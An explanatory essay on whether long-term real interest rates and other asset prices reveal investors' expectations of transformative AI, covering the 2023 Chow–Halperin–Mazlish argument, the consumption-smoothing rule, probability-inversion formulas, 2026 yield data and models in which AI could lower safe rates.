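# Can market prices reveal the probability of transformative AI?

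## The question and the terms it needs

Inferring the probability of transformative AI from market prices means working backwards from what investors pay for bonds, shares or other assets to what they expect AI to do. Economists already use this method for more ordinary events. For example, the gap between the returns on two kinds of US government bond gives a rough forecast of inflation. Its use for AI became a subject of debate in January 2023, when the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting such AI within 30 to 50 years. The debate since then has been mostly about economics and uses a few terms from finance.

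### Transformative AI and timelines

Transformative AI here means AI that either speeds up economic growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year, or causes human extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

This is a high bar. AI that raised US growth to 5% a year, faster than in the boom of the late 1990s, would not meet it. Some papers use weaker definitions. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) defines it as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. An investor could be nearly certain of that kind of AI and give 30% growth almost no chance, so evidence about one definition does not carry over to the other.

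An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date transformative AI arrives. The baseline in the 2023 essay came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for such forecasts. The essay's smoothed version gives a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052, which comes to about 45% by 2043. People with "short timelines" put much more probability on the next few years.

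### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Suppose the US government promises to pay $100 in 30 years, and investors bid for that promise today. The yield is the annual return that a buyer earns by holding the bond to the end. For a bond that makes a single payment of one unit after *h* years and costs *V* today, the yield is

y = V^(−1/h) − 1

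The 30-year promise yields 3% a year at a price of $41.20 and 4% at $30.83. The final payment is fixed, so a lower price means a higher yield. On a bond this long, one extra percentage point of yield reduces its value by a quarter. For example, a 30-year bond that the Treasury auctioned in August 2020 at a yield of 1.406% traded at around 48 cents on the dollar in July 2026 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*).

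Ordinary bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so their yields rise when investors expect inflation. On 19 May 2026 the 30-year US yield reached 5.2%, which The Straits Times' *A US inflation fear indicator just hit its highest* (2026) attributed to higher energy prices from the Iran war and growing government deficits. Anyone looking for expectations about AI in yields has to subtract expected inflation, which gives the real interest rate. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 2% can buy about 3% more goods at the end of the year.

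Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) let investors observe a real rate more or less directly. The Treasury raises their principal in line with consumer prices and pays interest on the larger sum. If consumer prices rise by 10%, the principal on $1,000 of TIPS with a 2% coupon grows to $1,100, and the yearly interest rises from $20 to $22. By Richter's figures, 30-year TIPS yielded 2.91% in mid-July 2026, and ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.06%. The difference of 2.15 percentage points is the breakeven rate, the average inflation rate at which the two bonds would return the same amount.

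TIPS yields reflect more than expectations about the economy. The market is small, with $2.16 trillion outstanding by Richter's count, or 6.8% of marketable Treasury debt, and the Federal Reserve holds more than a sixth of those TIPS. Richter attributes the 30-year TIPS yield of −0.6% at the end of 2021 to the Federal Reserve's purchases. If he is right, anyone who read that yield as a forecast about AI would have mistaken the effect of central bank policy for a forecast. Investors may also want extra return for holding a bond that is hard to sell (a liquidity premium) or one whose value swings over decades (a term premium). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, use four statistical models to remove term premiums and, in some models, liquidity premiums. Chow and colleagues used the raw yields and acknowledged that they are an imperfect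 measure.

### Why anyone trusts a price as a forecast

Reading a forecast off a price makes sense only if prices reflect what people know. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that they do. Economists usually state it in three forms:

- **Weak:** prices reflect all past prices, so studying charts earns no excess return.
- **Semi-strong:** prices reflect all public information, including company accounts, news reports and published research on AI.
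- **Strong:** prices reflect private information as well, so even an employee who knew about an unreleased AI model could not profit from knowing it.

The argument about AI relies on the semi-strong form of market efficiency, because the arguments for short timelines and most of the results behind them are public. It does not require prices to be correct. According to Chow and colleagues, today's price is almost certainly wrong, but nobody knows in which direction, and after an adjustment for risk it is the best available guess.

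The case for trusting that guess rests on incentives. A trader who thinks a bond is too expensive can sell it, which pushes the price towards the trader's estimate. If many people compete to do this, large and obvious mistakes should not last long. The 2023 essay adds two cases in which investors did remarkably well. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they appear to have worked out which contractor was responsible before officials had released any definitive information. In 1954, after the public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, the shares of lithium producers rose by 461% while those of companies producing other candidate metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research institute, concluded from the share prices that the bomb used lithium, but RAND's leadership suppressed his paper.

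These examples support a fairly narrow claim. Investors in aerospace or mining companies already had good reason to ask which company would gain or lose, and the event had already happened. Forecasting an unprecedented event decades ahead is a different task. Chow and colleagues list tests of market forecasts over longer horizons among the work still to be done.

### The dilemma of January 2023

The US 30-year real interest rate stood at 1.6% at the end of 2022, after averaging 0.7% over the year. Chow and colleagues argued that it would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI, because people who expect to be either vastly richer or dead soon have little reason to save. Either investors are roughly right and transformative AI is probably a long way off, or investors are badly wrong and people who expect it soon could profit by betting that real rates will rise, or could borrow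 cheaply and spend the money now. Chow and colleagues estimated that a correction would be worth at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish leaned towards the first possibility, though they described their argument as "only one model among a mixture of models" for thinking about timelines. In November 2023 they recast it as an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

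In a comment on the original essay, one reader argued that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that almost no traders with enough money to affect prices had thought about transformative AI.

The dilemma also assumes that the theory linking AI to interest rates is sound. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient market hypothesis, pointed out in 1970 that nobody can call a price wrong without a theory of what the right price would be. When a price differs from what the theory predicts, either one could be wrong. So if the theory leaves out something important, real rates could be low even when timelines are short and investors are well informed.

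### Laboratories and bond markets in 2026

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, contrasted the AI industry's expectations with those of bond investors in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded on 31 March. He said people in San Francisco were committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the belief that something like another Industrial Revolution was coming soon. Some of them took 30% growth within five years very seriously. On the morning of the interview, he had found the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He concluded that investors did not expect a transformation of that size in the next five or ten years, and maybe not in the next twenty. Halperin does think growth could accelerate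 rapidly in the longer run if AI comes close to automating all human labour.

His account of San Francisco is second-hand, and "San Francisco" includes laboratory executives, engineers and investors who may not share one timeline. The spending is easier to verify. The largest technology companies had issued nearly $280 billion in debt to pay for AI by early September, according to a count by the investment firm Merrill cited in Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. This borrowing shows confidence in AI as a business, but the borrowers may not expect growth close to 30%, because a data centre can earn enough to repay its debt when growth is 4%. Wachter and Wachter (2026), whose work Andrews and Farboodi summarise, try to infer expected economic growth from the technology companies' capital spending and from industry forecasts, using a structural model. Their estimate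 is high but very uncertain.

Real rates kept climbing after Halperin's interview. The 30-year rate rose from 2.75% in March to 2.91% in mid-July. It was about 3.5% in early October, according to the market column *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026). On 19 November the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%. That was the highest for that maturity since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a German report on the auction.

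Commentators have started to link the rise to AI. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested in late August that it may reflect an expected productivity boom. The October column takes a similar view because real yields had risen while inflation expectations had not. But it also notes that one widely used estimate of the term premium had reached a 12-year high, and a higher term premium can raise real yields without any change in expected growth. Heavy borrowing is another possible explanation. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade with bond sales by AI companies and governments. The explanations are hard to separate even when yields fall. The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet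 gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) describes a week in which the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 5.5% on worries about AI companies and ten-year yields dropped by about 0.17 percentage points. Weaker growth prospects would produce that pattern, but so would an expectation that fewer AI bonds will compete for buyers.

According to Financial Express, strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes for productivity and growth. The ten-year yield rose by 1.2 percentage points between the start of 2026 and early October. If ING's shares apply to that rise, growth hopes account for about 0.17 points of it. Christensen and Rudebusch are more sceptical, finding that news about AI does not explain the increase in underlying real rates since 2020.

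The model in the 2023 essay implies that a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. Between the end of 2022 and October 2026, the rate rose by about 1.9 points from all causes. That rise is too small to overturn Halperin's conclusion about the next ten years, but a reader who attributed all of it to AI would have to accept that transformative AI is a real possibility over a longer period.

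### What a reader of prices has to settle

Turning a yield into a probability takes five steps, and a mistake in an early one spoils everything after it.

1. **What would the price be if investors expected transformative AI?** A real rate of 3.5% means little until a theory supplies a figure to compare it with.
2. **Does that theory hold?** Policymakers disagree even about the direction of the effect. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise real interest rates by increasing the demand for capital and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, argues that AI will hold down inflation by expanding what the economy can produce, which would leave room for lower rates.
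3. **Which asset gives the clearest reading?** Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth might make them very valuable, so a single share price can hide two large and opposite expectations. Halperin prefers real interest rates because, on his theory, both outcomes push them up.
4. **Whose beliefs does the price contain?** Traders count roughly in proportion to the money behind them. A well-informed person who has no capital, or whose employer does not make bets lasting many years, has almost no effect on a 30-year bond.
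5. **What does silence mean?** Investors may have studied transformative AI and judged it unlikely, or they may never have considered it. Some may expect it and see no profitable way to trade on the belief. All three could leave the same low interest rate.

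## Turning a long-term interest rate into a probability

A long-term interest rate depends on how likely investors think transformative AI is and on how much they expect to value money once it arrives. A bond price reflects only the product of the two, so isolating the probability requires a theory of what money will be worth to investors then.

### Why a price is not a probability

Imagine a contract that pays $1 in 30 years, but only if transformative AI has arrived by then. An investor who gives arrival a 50% chance would probably pay much less than 50 cents for it. If the economy has been growing at 30% a year, the holder is already rich and an extra dollar adds little. Suppose the holder would care about that dollar a tenth as much as about a dollar today. The contract is then worth five cents:

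0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Economists call the 0.1 the stochastic discount factor for that outcome, and the five cents its state price. A 5% chance of arrival would produce the same price if people valued a dollar in that world as much as they do now. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell these two cases apart.

An ordinary bond is a bundle of such contracts, one for each possible future. Its price is

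V = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

where each *p* is the probability of a future and each *m* is the discount factor there. If a dollar in the world without transformative AI is worth a full dollar today, the bond in this example costs 5 + 50 = 55 cents. The future with transformative AI accounts for only 9% of that price, although the investor gives it a 50% chance. Economists call the 9% a risk-neutral probability. Interest rates reflect forecasts weighted in this way, as Chow and colleagues note in the 2023 essay.

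After human extinction the discount factor is zero, because nobody is left to spend the money. Andrews and Farboodi add the case of an economy so abundant that another dollar is useless to everyone. In both cases, a contract that pays only after the event is worthless today, however likely the event is. A higher probability of the event affects an ordinary bond only by lowering its price.

Andrews and Farboodi infer from this that the breakeven inflation rate contains no information about extinction. The 30-year rate depends on the ratio between the prices of a 30-year TIPS and an ordinary 30-year Treasury bond, which pay on the same date. If investors come to believe in a 20% chance of extinction before that date, both lose a fifth of their value and the ratio stays the same. Any information about extinction has to come from the level of real interest rates.

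### The consumption-smoothing rule

Economists derive the discount factor from an ordinary decision about whether to spend money now or save it. Suppose a person spends one unit less this year and buys a bond that returns 1 + r units next year. The cost is the satisfaction that the last unit of spending would have brought, which economists call marginal utility and write as u′(C₀). The benefit is the marginal utility of the extra units next year. The person counts it a little less because it comes later (a factor β) and enjoys it only if still alive (with probability *s*). People stop adjusting their saving when cost and benefit are equal:

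u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × β × s × E[u′(C₁)]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen. If the right-hand side were larger for most people, they would try to buy bonds, so bond prices would rise and *r* would fall until the two sides were equal. Economists call this equality the Euler equation.

A further assumption turns it into a rule with separate terms. Suppose the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 1, the case economists call log utility, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With γ = 2, that person values it a quarter as much. If random variation in growth follows a bell curve, the Euler equation becomes

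r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

- ρ is impatience. With ρ at 1%, a person who expects no other change in circumstances wants 1% interest before agreeing to wait a year.
- δ is the annual risk of death. A lender with a 2% chance of not being there to collect wants about 2% more.
- γg is risk aversion multiplied by expected growth in consumption. People who expect to be 2% richer next year value money then 2% less if γ = 1, and 4% less if γ = 2. They need that much extra interest to make saving worthwhile.
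- ½γ²v is the effect of uncertainty, where *v* is the variance of growth. It lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution when they might end up poor. In normal times it is tiny. If growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points and γ = 1, it subtracts 0.02 points.

Chow and colleagues give an equivalent rule in their November 2023 paper, with the risk of death included in ρ. In their essay, σ is the γ used here, but in the paper, σ is 1/γ.

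The prospect of explosive growth raises *g*, and the prospect of extinction raises δ. Both terms have a plus sign, so either prospect raises real rates. Chow and colleagues calculate that, with log utility and 1% impatience, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would lift the real rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

The 31% figure assumes that everyone knows growth will be 30%. If investors are uncertain, the real rate can be much lower. Suppose they think growth over the next 30 years is equally likely to be 2% or 30% a year. A 30-year bond keeps its full value in the slow-growth scenario, so its price can fall by only about half, which raises the real rate from 3% to about 5.3%. Applying the rule to average growth of 16% would wrongly give 17%. Slow-growth scenarios account for most of a bond's value, so they keep its yield low even when average expected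 growth is very high.

There is a separate dispute over whether expected growth must raise safe interest rates. In some models with unequal gains or new kinds of goods, it leaves them unchanged or even lowers them.

### Working backwards from the yield

The two-world example leads to a simple formula. Assume that a bond's payoff is worth nothing to its holder if transformative AI has arrived before the bond matures. Call the chance of arrival within *N* years *q*, and call the price of the bond without any such chance V₀. The bond is then worth

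V = (1 − q) × V₀

With continuously compounded interest, a bond's yield is −ln(V)/N, so the chance of arrival raises the yield by

Δy = −ln(1 − q) / N

and solving for the probability gives

q = 1 − e^(−N × Δy)

| Chance of arrival before maturity | Rise in a 10-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 26% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
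| 75% | 13.9 points | 4.6 points |

The rise in the yield equals the average chance of arrival per year, defined the way engineers define a failure rate. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years raises the yield three times as much as a 50% chance within 30 years, because the annual rate is three times as high.

Bonds of different maturities therefore provide information about when investors expect transformative AI to arrive. If investors expected a 50% chance of arrival in the next ten years and none afterwards, the 10-year yield would rise by 6.9 points and the 30-year yield by only 2.3. If the same annual chance continued for the full 30 years, both yields would rise by 6.9 points, and the cumulative chance would reach 87.5%. The 2023 essay's figure of 6.5 points for a 50% chance within ten years is close to the second calculation and would make little sense if the risk stopped after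 a decade.

The formula can also turn a probability into a yield. The essay's version of the Cotra timeline implies about a 63% chance of arrival over the 30 years to 2052. On the worthless-payoff assumption, investors who believed this would have demanded about 3.3 percentage points of extra yield, so the 1.6% yield at the end of 2022 would have been about −1.7% without AI. That would be a strange average to expect over 30 years of normal growth, though a rate that low was possible, since the same yield had been slightly negative as recently as March 2022.

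Treating the payoff as worthless is exact for extinction but approximate for growth. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 30% halfway through the life of a 30-year bond. Under log utility, a dollar at maturity is then worth 1.5% of what it would have been without the jump, which is close enough to zero. If the jump comes three years before maturity, people have had little time to get rich and the dollar keeps 43% of its value. The formula treats the payoff as worthless in both cases. If most of the probability of a jump falls shortly before maturity, yields would therefore rise by less than the formula predicts.

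Milder accelerations cause a more serious problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth is 5% instead of 2% for the last 20 of the 30 years. With faster growth, people end up about 1.8 times as rich, so under log utility they value an extra dollar 55% as much. The bond loses 0.5 × 0.45, or about 23%, of its value, and its yield rises by about 0.85 points.

No outcome in this example meets the definition of transformative AI, but putting the 0.85 points into the inversion formula would still give a 23% chance of it. A certainty of moderately faster growth could produce the same long-term yield as a modest chance of explosive growth or extinction. A single yield can't distinguish these cases, because that takes at least two numbers.

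### Current yields under three baselines

Applying the formula requires a baseline, meaning the real yield that investors would demand if they gave transformative AI no chance at all. Nobody can observe it. Three candidates are:

- 1.6%, the actual yield at the end of 2022.
- 2%, which the consumption-smoothing rule gives for log utility, 1% impatience and growth of 1% per person. Chow and colleagues use this case in their paper and describe it as not far from the level in advanced economies.
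- 3%, which the same rule gives for growth of 2%.

Applying the formula to the 30-year TIPS yield that Halperin gave in the Mercatus Center interview, and to the July and October readings, gives the following chances of transformative AI arriving within 30 years.

| Baseline | March 2026 (2.75%) | July 2026 (2.91%) | October 2026 (about 3.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 29% | 32% | 43% |
| 2% | 20% | 24% | 36% |
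| 3% | none | none | 14% |

The choice of baseline affects the estimated probability more than six months of rising yields did. On the same day in March, a 3% baseline would have shown no sign of transformative AI, while a 1.6% baseline would have implied a probability of almost a third, though both baselines come from reasonable assumptions.

Another weakness of the 1.6% baseline is that it already reflects whatever investors believed about AI in December 2022. If they gave transformative AI a 10% chance then, the October figure in the top row becomes 49% instead of 43%. When the baseline is a past yield, the formula gives the change in investors' beliefs since then but not what they believed at the start.

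The formula also attributes the whole difference between the yield and the baseline to AI, including any part that comes from deficits, corporate borrowing or the term premium. Economists disagree about the sign of some of these effects. Christensen and Rudebusch mention that Stephen Miran, as a Federal Reserve governor, argued that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing the natural rate (the short-term real rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had passed) strongly downwards. The calculations in the table understate the probability if Miran was right and the true baseline has fallen, but overstate it badly if deficits have pushed the baseline up by a percentage point.

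Chow and colleagues recognise that ageing, longer retirement and slower population growth also affect real interest rates, but argue that a shock as large as transformative AI should outweigh all other influences. This is persuasive when looking for near-certain explosive growth, since no demographic trend adds 28 percentage points to an interest rate, but much less so for the probabilities in the table, where one point of yield separates 0% from 26%.

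Real yields have often moved that far for other reasons. The 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% by the end of the year. With the March yield as a baseline, the formula would imply that investors had come to believe transformative AI had at least a 38% chance of arriving within 30 years. But the obvious explanation for the rise is that the Federal Reserve was rapidly raising interest rates to bring down inflation.

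The level of real yields can also be hard to reconcile with the rule. In autumn 2021 the UK government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, according to Chow and colleagues. A buyer who holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the original purchasing power. If people are impatient and expect the economy to grow, the rule produces such a low yield only when uncertainty is very large. A common explanation is that British pension funds need inflation-linked bonds to match the pensions they have promised, and will pay almost any price for them. If such demand can move a yield by several points, the baseline yield is uncertain by at least as much as the signal from AI.

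### Do real interest rates follow growth?

The inversion is useful only if real rates respond to expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues first plotted the real yield on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada against each economy's growth over the next 10 years. They did the same over 15 and 20 years for the US and the UK. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth.

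A line through the data matches the US ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 with growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and the UK yield of −0.2% with growth of 0.7%. Each extra percentage point of yield therefore goes with roughly one extra point of growth, so a ten-year yield of 3% would correspond to growth of about 4%. That would be a remarkable decade for the US, but it is far below 30%. Chow and colleagues themselves describe the exercise as taking the results "far too seriously".

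The charts are weaker evidence than they look because they contain few independent observations. US data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only one non-overlapping 20-year period, as did the UK data. Yields measured in 2000 and 2001, for example, are each compared with the next 20 years of growth, and 19 of those years are the same. The essay adds ten-year nominal rates and nominal growth for 39 countries, with data going back to 1954, and finds a similar pattern. But inflation raises both, so the pattern could appear even if real rates and real growth were unrelated. Chow and colleagues treat the nominal data as much weaker evidence.

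The November 2023 paper has a better test, because it compares yields with what forecasters expected at the time. Chow and colleagues took ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries over about 30 years. For countries with inflation-linked bonds, they used the yields on those bonds as the real rate. For the wider group, they subtracted forecast inflation from the ten-year yield on ordinary bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk, derived from the price of insurance against default. They estimated how much the real rate rises when expected growth rises by one percentage point.

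| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Ordinary bonds: consumption growth | Ordinary bonds: GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues most trust the estimates that compare changes, which average 0.53, because errors in measuring default risk partly cancel out. Under the rule, the slope is γ, so an extra point of expected growth adds about half a point to the real rate instead of the full point that log utility implies. With γ = 0.53, the mild scenario of possible 5% growth would add about 0.5 points to the 30-year yield instead of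 0.85.

Random errors in the surveys' measures of expectations could partly explain the low slope, since they make the response look weaker than it is. Even with the lower slope, transformative AI would have a large effect. If growth jumped to 30% halfway through a 30-year bond's life, the bond's payoff would keep about 11% of its value.

The same regressions provide weaker support for the baseline, the real rate expected without AI. Changes in expected growth account for between 1% and 10% of the variation in real-rate changes, and Chow and colleagues accept that the basic rule is unlikely to be a complete explanation. The regression in levels also has a negative intercept. With inflation-linked bonds and expected consumption growth of 2%, it gives a ten-year real rate of about −0.8%, nearly four percentage points below the 3% that the rule gives with log utility. Expected growth seems to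 push real rates in the predicted direction, but neither the theory nor the data is precise enough to fix the baseline to within a percentage point or two.

Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. They attribute these weaker results to measurement, because the studies used shorter-term interest rates, other estimates of inflation, or both.

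Each of these choices could hide a real connection. Over a year or two, a central bank that sets rates high slows the economy, so high real rates go with low growth. Over decades, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of expected growth on rates should dominate. A study of short-term rates mixes the two effects.

The other difficulty is estimating expected inflation. Many historical studies do this by projecting recent inflation forwards. Chow and colleagues point out that in September 2023 this method would have forecast US inflation of 3.7% for the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point in expected inflation produces an equal error in the estimated real rate, which is about as large as the effects under study.

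Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates better than the data in older studies. But these bonds are so new that they cover a shorter period than the older studies, only a few decades, in which growth in rich countries varied by a few percentage points. A June 2026 version of their paper still finds that real rates are positively related to both expected and realised growth across countries, according to Andrews and Farboodi. This correlation doesn't establish that expected growth raises rates. The 2023 version described a causal test, still in progress, that used announcements of valuable patents as shocks to growth expectations. None of the data include growth close to 30%, so extrapolating from ordinary booms to transformative AI relies on the theory.

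### Do people save less when they expect to die?

No dataset contains an extinction, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no existing evidence on how existential risk affects real rates. One reader of their essay doubted the whole mechanism, arguing that people who expect doomsday would not borrow heavily to spend on luxuries. A card player who is losing plays as though the remaining cards could still save the game, because good play matters only if they can. Someone who fears extinction might likewise plan for survival, because they would be in serious trouble if they had spent everything and the world carried on.

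A simple budget shows how far this is true. Suppose someone has $900,000 to spend over 30 years, earns no interest and feels no impatience. Without any risk, the best plan is to spend $30,000 a year. Now add a 50% chance that the world ends after ten years. With log utility, the best plan is $45,000 a year for the first decade and $22,500 a year after that. With γ = 4, which describes a more cautious person, it is about $33,600 a year followed by $28,200, so the risk raises spending in the first decade by only 12%.

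The effect on interest rates does not shrink in the same way. A dollar that this person sets aside for the years after the danger has only a 50% chance of being useful. To make the person content with spending $30,000 a year throughout, a bond that matures just after year ten would have to double the buyer's money, which takes a yield of about 7% a year, whether γ is 1 or 4. A cautious person changes spending less in response to the risk, but also needs a larger change in interest rates to alter a spending plan, and the two effects cancel out. In an economy that produces a fixed amount, people cannot all spend more at once, so only the interest rate adjusts. Chow and colleagues derive their result under this simplifying assumption.

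The objection is therefore weak as an argument about the size of spending changes, but stronger as a claim about psychology. If people ignore the futures in which they die and plan as though they will survive, the δ term disappears from the rule and extinction risk does not affect bond yields. The best available evidence on whether people do this comes from those whose own life expectancy changed.

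Chow and colleagues review several such studies. Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS therapy that reached different parts of Malawi at different times. Where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Ciancio and colleagues (2020), also in Malawi, gave information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in agriculture and livestock. This experiment is especially relevant to bond markets because it changed people's beliefs without changing their health.

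Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that reduces life expectancy to around 60 years. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and found that each additional year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3%. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) used US survey data and found lower saving rates among people who were pessimistic about their survival, after accounting for their attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

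These studies are good evidence that people do not ignore the possibility of dying, but they do not show how far an interest rate would move. Most of them measure investment in education or farms, and a degree is a much worse investment than a bond for someone who will fall ill in middle age. The studies could understate the effect of expected extinction, because a parent with a fatal illness may save more for the children, whereas extinction would kill the children too. They could also overstate it, because a genetic test result is far more vivid than a probability in a forecast about AI, and people may respond to it much more strongly.

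Fear of nuclear war would be a closer comparison because such a war threatens everyone together, but Chow and colleagues' summaries of the research conflict. The essay cites a few papers in which people who perceived a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. The November 2023 paper reports the opposite pattern in the literature, including in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and in comparisons over time during the Cold War. It also cites a comparison of 19 rich countries in which greater fear went with lower national saving. Even a consistent result would be hard to use, because most people could expect to survive some nuclear wars, and survivors would value any savings they still had.

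If savers respond to the risk of death, but less than the rule assumes, a low real yield is weaker evidence against extinction than the formula suggests. Suppose they give that risk half the weight the rule assumes. With a 3% baseline and all of the excess yield due to extinction risk, the October yield of about 3.5% would then correspond to a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years instead of 14%.

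## Checking whether expected growth must raise safe interest rates

The consumption-smoothing rule treats the economy as one average person who shares in all growth, keeps buying the same sorts of goods and lends to a government certain to repay. If any of these assumptions is wrong, investors could expect very rapid growth while safe interest rates stay flat or fall. Economists have proposed several models in which this happens, some of them to explain why Treasury yields have tended to fall around AI model releases.

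### When bond buyers miss the gains

Suppose AI is about to replace most workers. The owners of AI companies expect their consumption to grow by 20% a year, while workers expect theirs to shrink by 1% a year and want to save. With log utility and 1% impatience, the rule gives an interest rate of 21% for the owners and 0% for the workers. If only the workers trade bonds, the safe rate is zero even though the economy is growing fast.

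Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a full model along these lines in his 2026 paper *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The blog Marginal Revolution reprints the abstract in a post of the same name. In his baseline, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, and the safe rate falls to near zero. Under log utility, the consumption-smoothing rule would have raised the safe rate by nine percentage points. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, widens from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

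Growth of 11% falls well short of the 30% that defines transformative AI here, though nothing in the mechanism obviously stops at 11%.

The weak point is the assumption that owners stay out of the bond market. Someone who expects to be far richer next year should want to borrow heavily at a rate of zero, and that borrowing would push the rate up. Something has to prevent it, such as lenders insisting on collateral or owners fearing that a fall in share prices would ruin them. Workers also need a reason not to buy shares that return 20 percentage points more than bonds. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research in which different people price safe and risky assets, so the assumption has some support, though many large holders of Treasury bonds, such as pension funds, also own shares. Andrews and Farboodi also note that Chow and colleagues' prediction still holds in some models where people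 cannot insure against every risk.

The equity premium offers a way to check the model. If the safe rate is zero and the premium is 20%, the expected return on shares is 20% a year. With a dividend yield of, say, 1.5%, investors would have to expect dividends to grow by more than 18% a year for a very long time. Anyone who uses the model to explain low bond yields also has to accept that dividend forecast.

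### A race to own capital

A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had reached the opposite conclusion. AI takes over all human labour in this model, and households receive shares of the AI labour according to how much capital they own when it arrives. Household *i* gets an amount proportional to

(kᵢ / K)^λ

where kᵢ is its capital, K is the average and λ measures how much wealth matters. With λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. With λ = 0 everyone gets the same amount, and the model reduces to Chow and colleagues' growth scenario.

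Households that expect this cut their spending and buy capital before transformative AI arrives. The extra capital lowers its ordinary return, but they accept that because owning capital also gives them a claim on future AI labour. Since all households do the same, none gains an advantage over the others. Bonds give no such claim, so they have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. Maresca took arrival dates from Cotra's forecasts and the forecasting site Metaculus, and assumed that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year on arrival. Under these assumptions, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for capital.

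Both of Maresca's models move income from workers to owners, so redistribution alone doesn't determine whether interest rates rise or fall. The direction depends on whether bond buyers can also buy the asset that gains. In the 2025 model, every household can buy capital, so bonds have to offer a competitive return. In the 2026 model, the people who price bonds don't share in the gains, and they save because they expect to be poorer.

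The 2025 result also depends on the formula counting capital but not bonds when allocating AI labour. If $1,000 of Treasury bonds secured as much AI labour as $1,000 of shares, the two would have to offer roughly the same return, and in this model the return on capital falls as savings accumulate. It is hard to see why a political settlement that favoured the rich would exclude rich bondholders. Interest rates in 2026 are far below 10–16%, so either investors do not share Cotra's timeline or no such race is under way.

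### Rich households that save more

Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income than poor people do. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, revised July 2026), AI turns this habit into a force on interest rates. AI systems take over tasks from workers, and the income from those tasks goes to the owners of capital. The owners save most of it. With more savings looking for a home, the interest rate falls, which makes it cheaper to maintain a large stock of AI capital. In the long run, the rate in Caballero's model is

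R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake. If impatience is 4% and θW starts at 1, the rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth triples, it falls to 1%.

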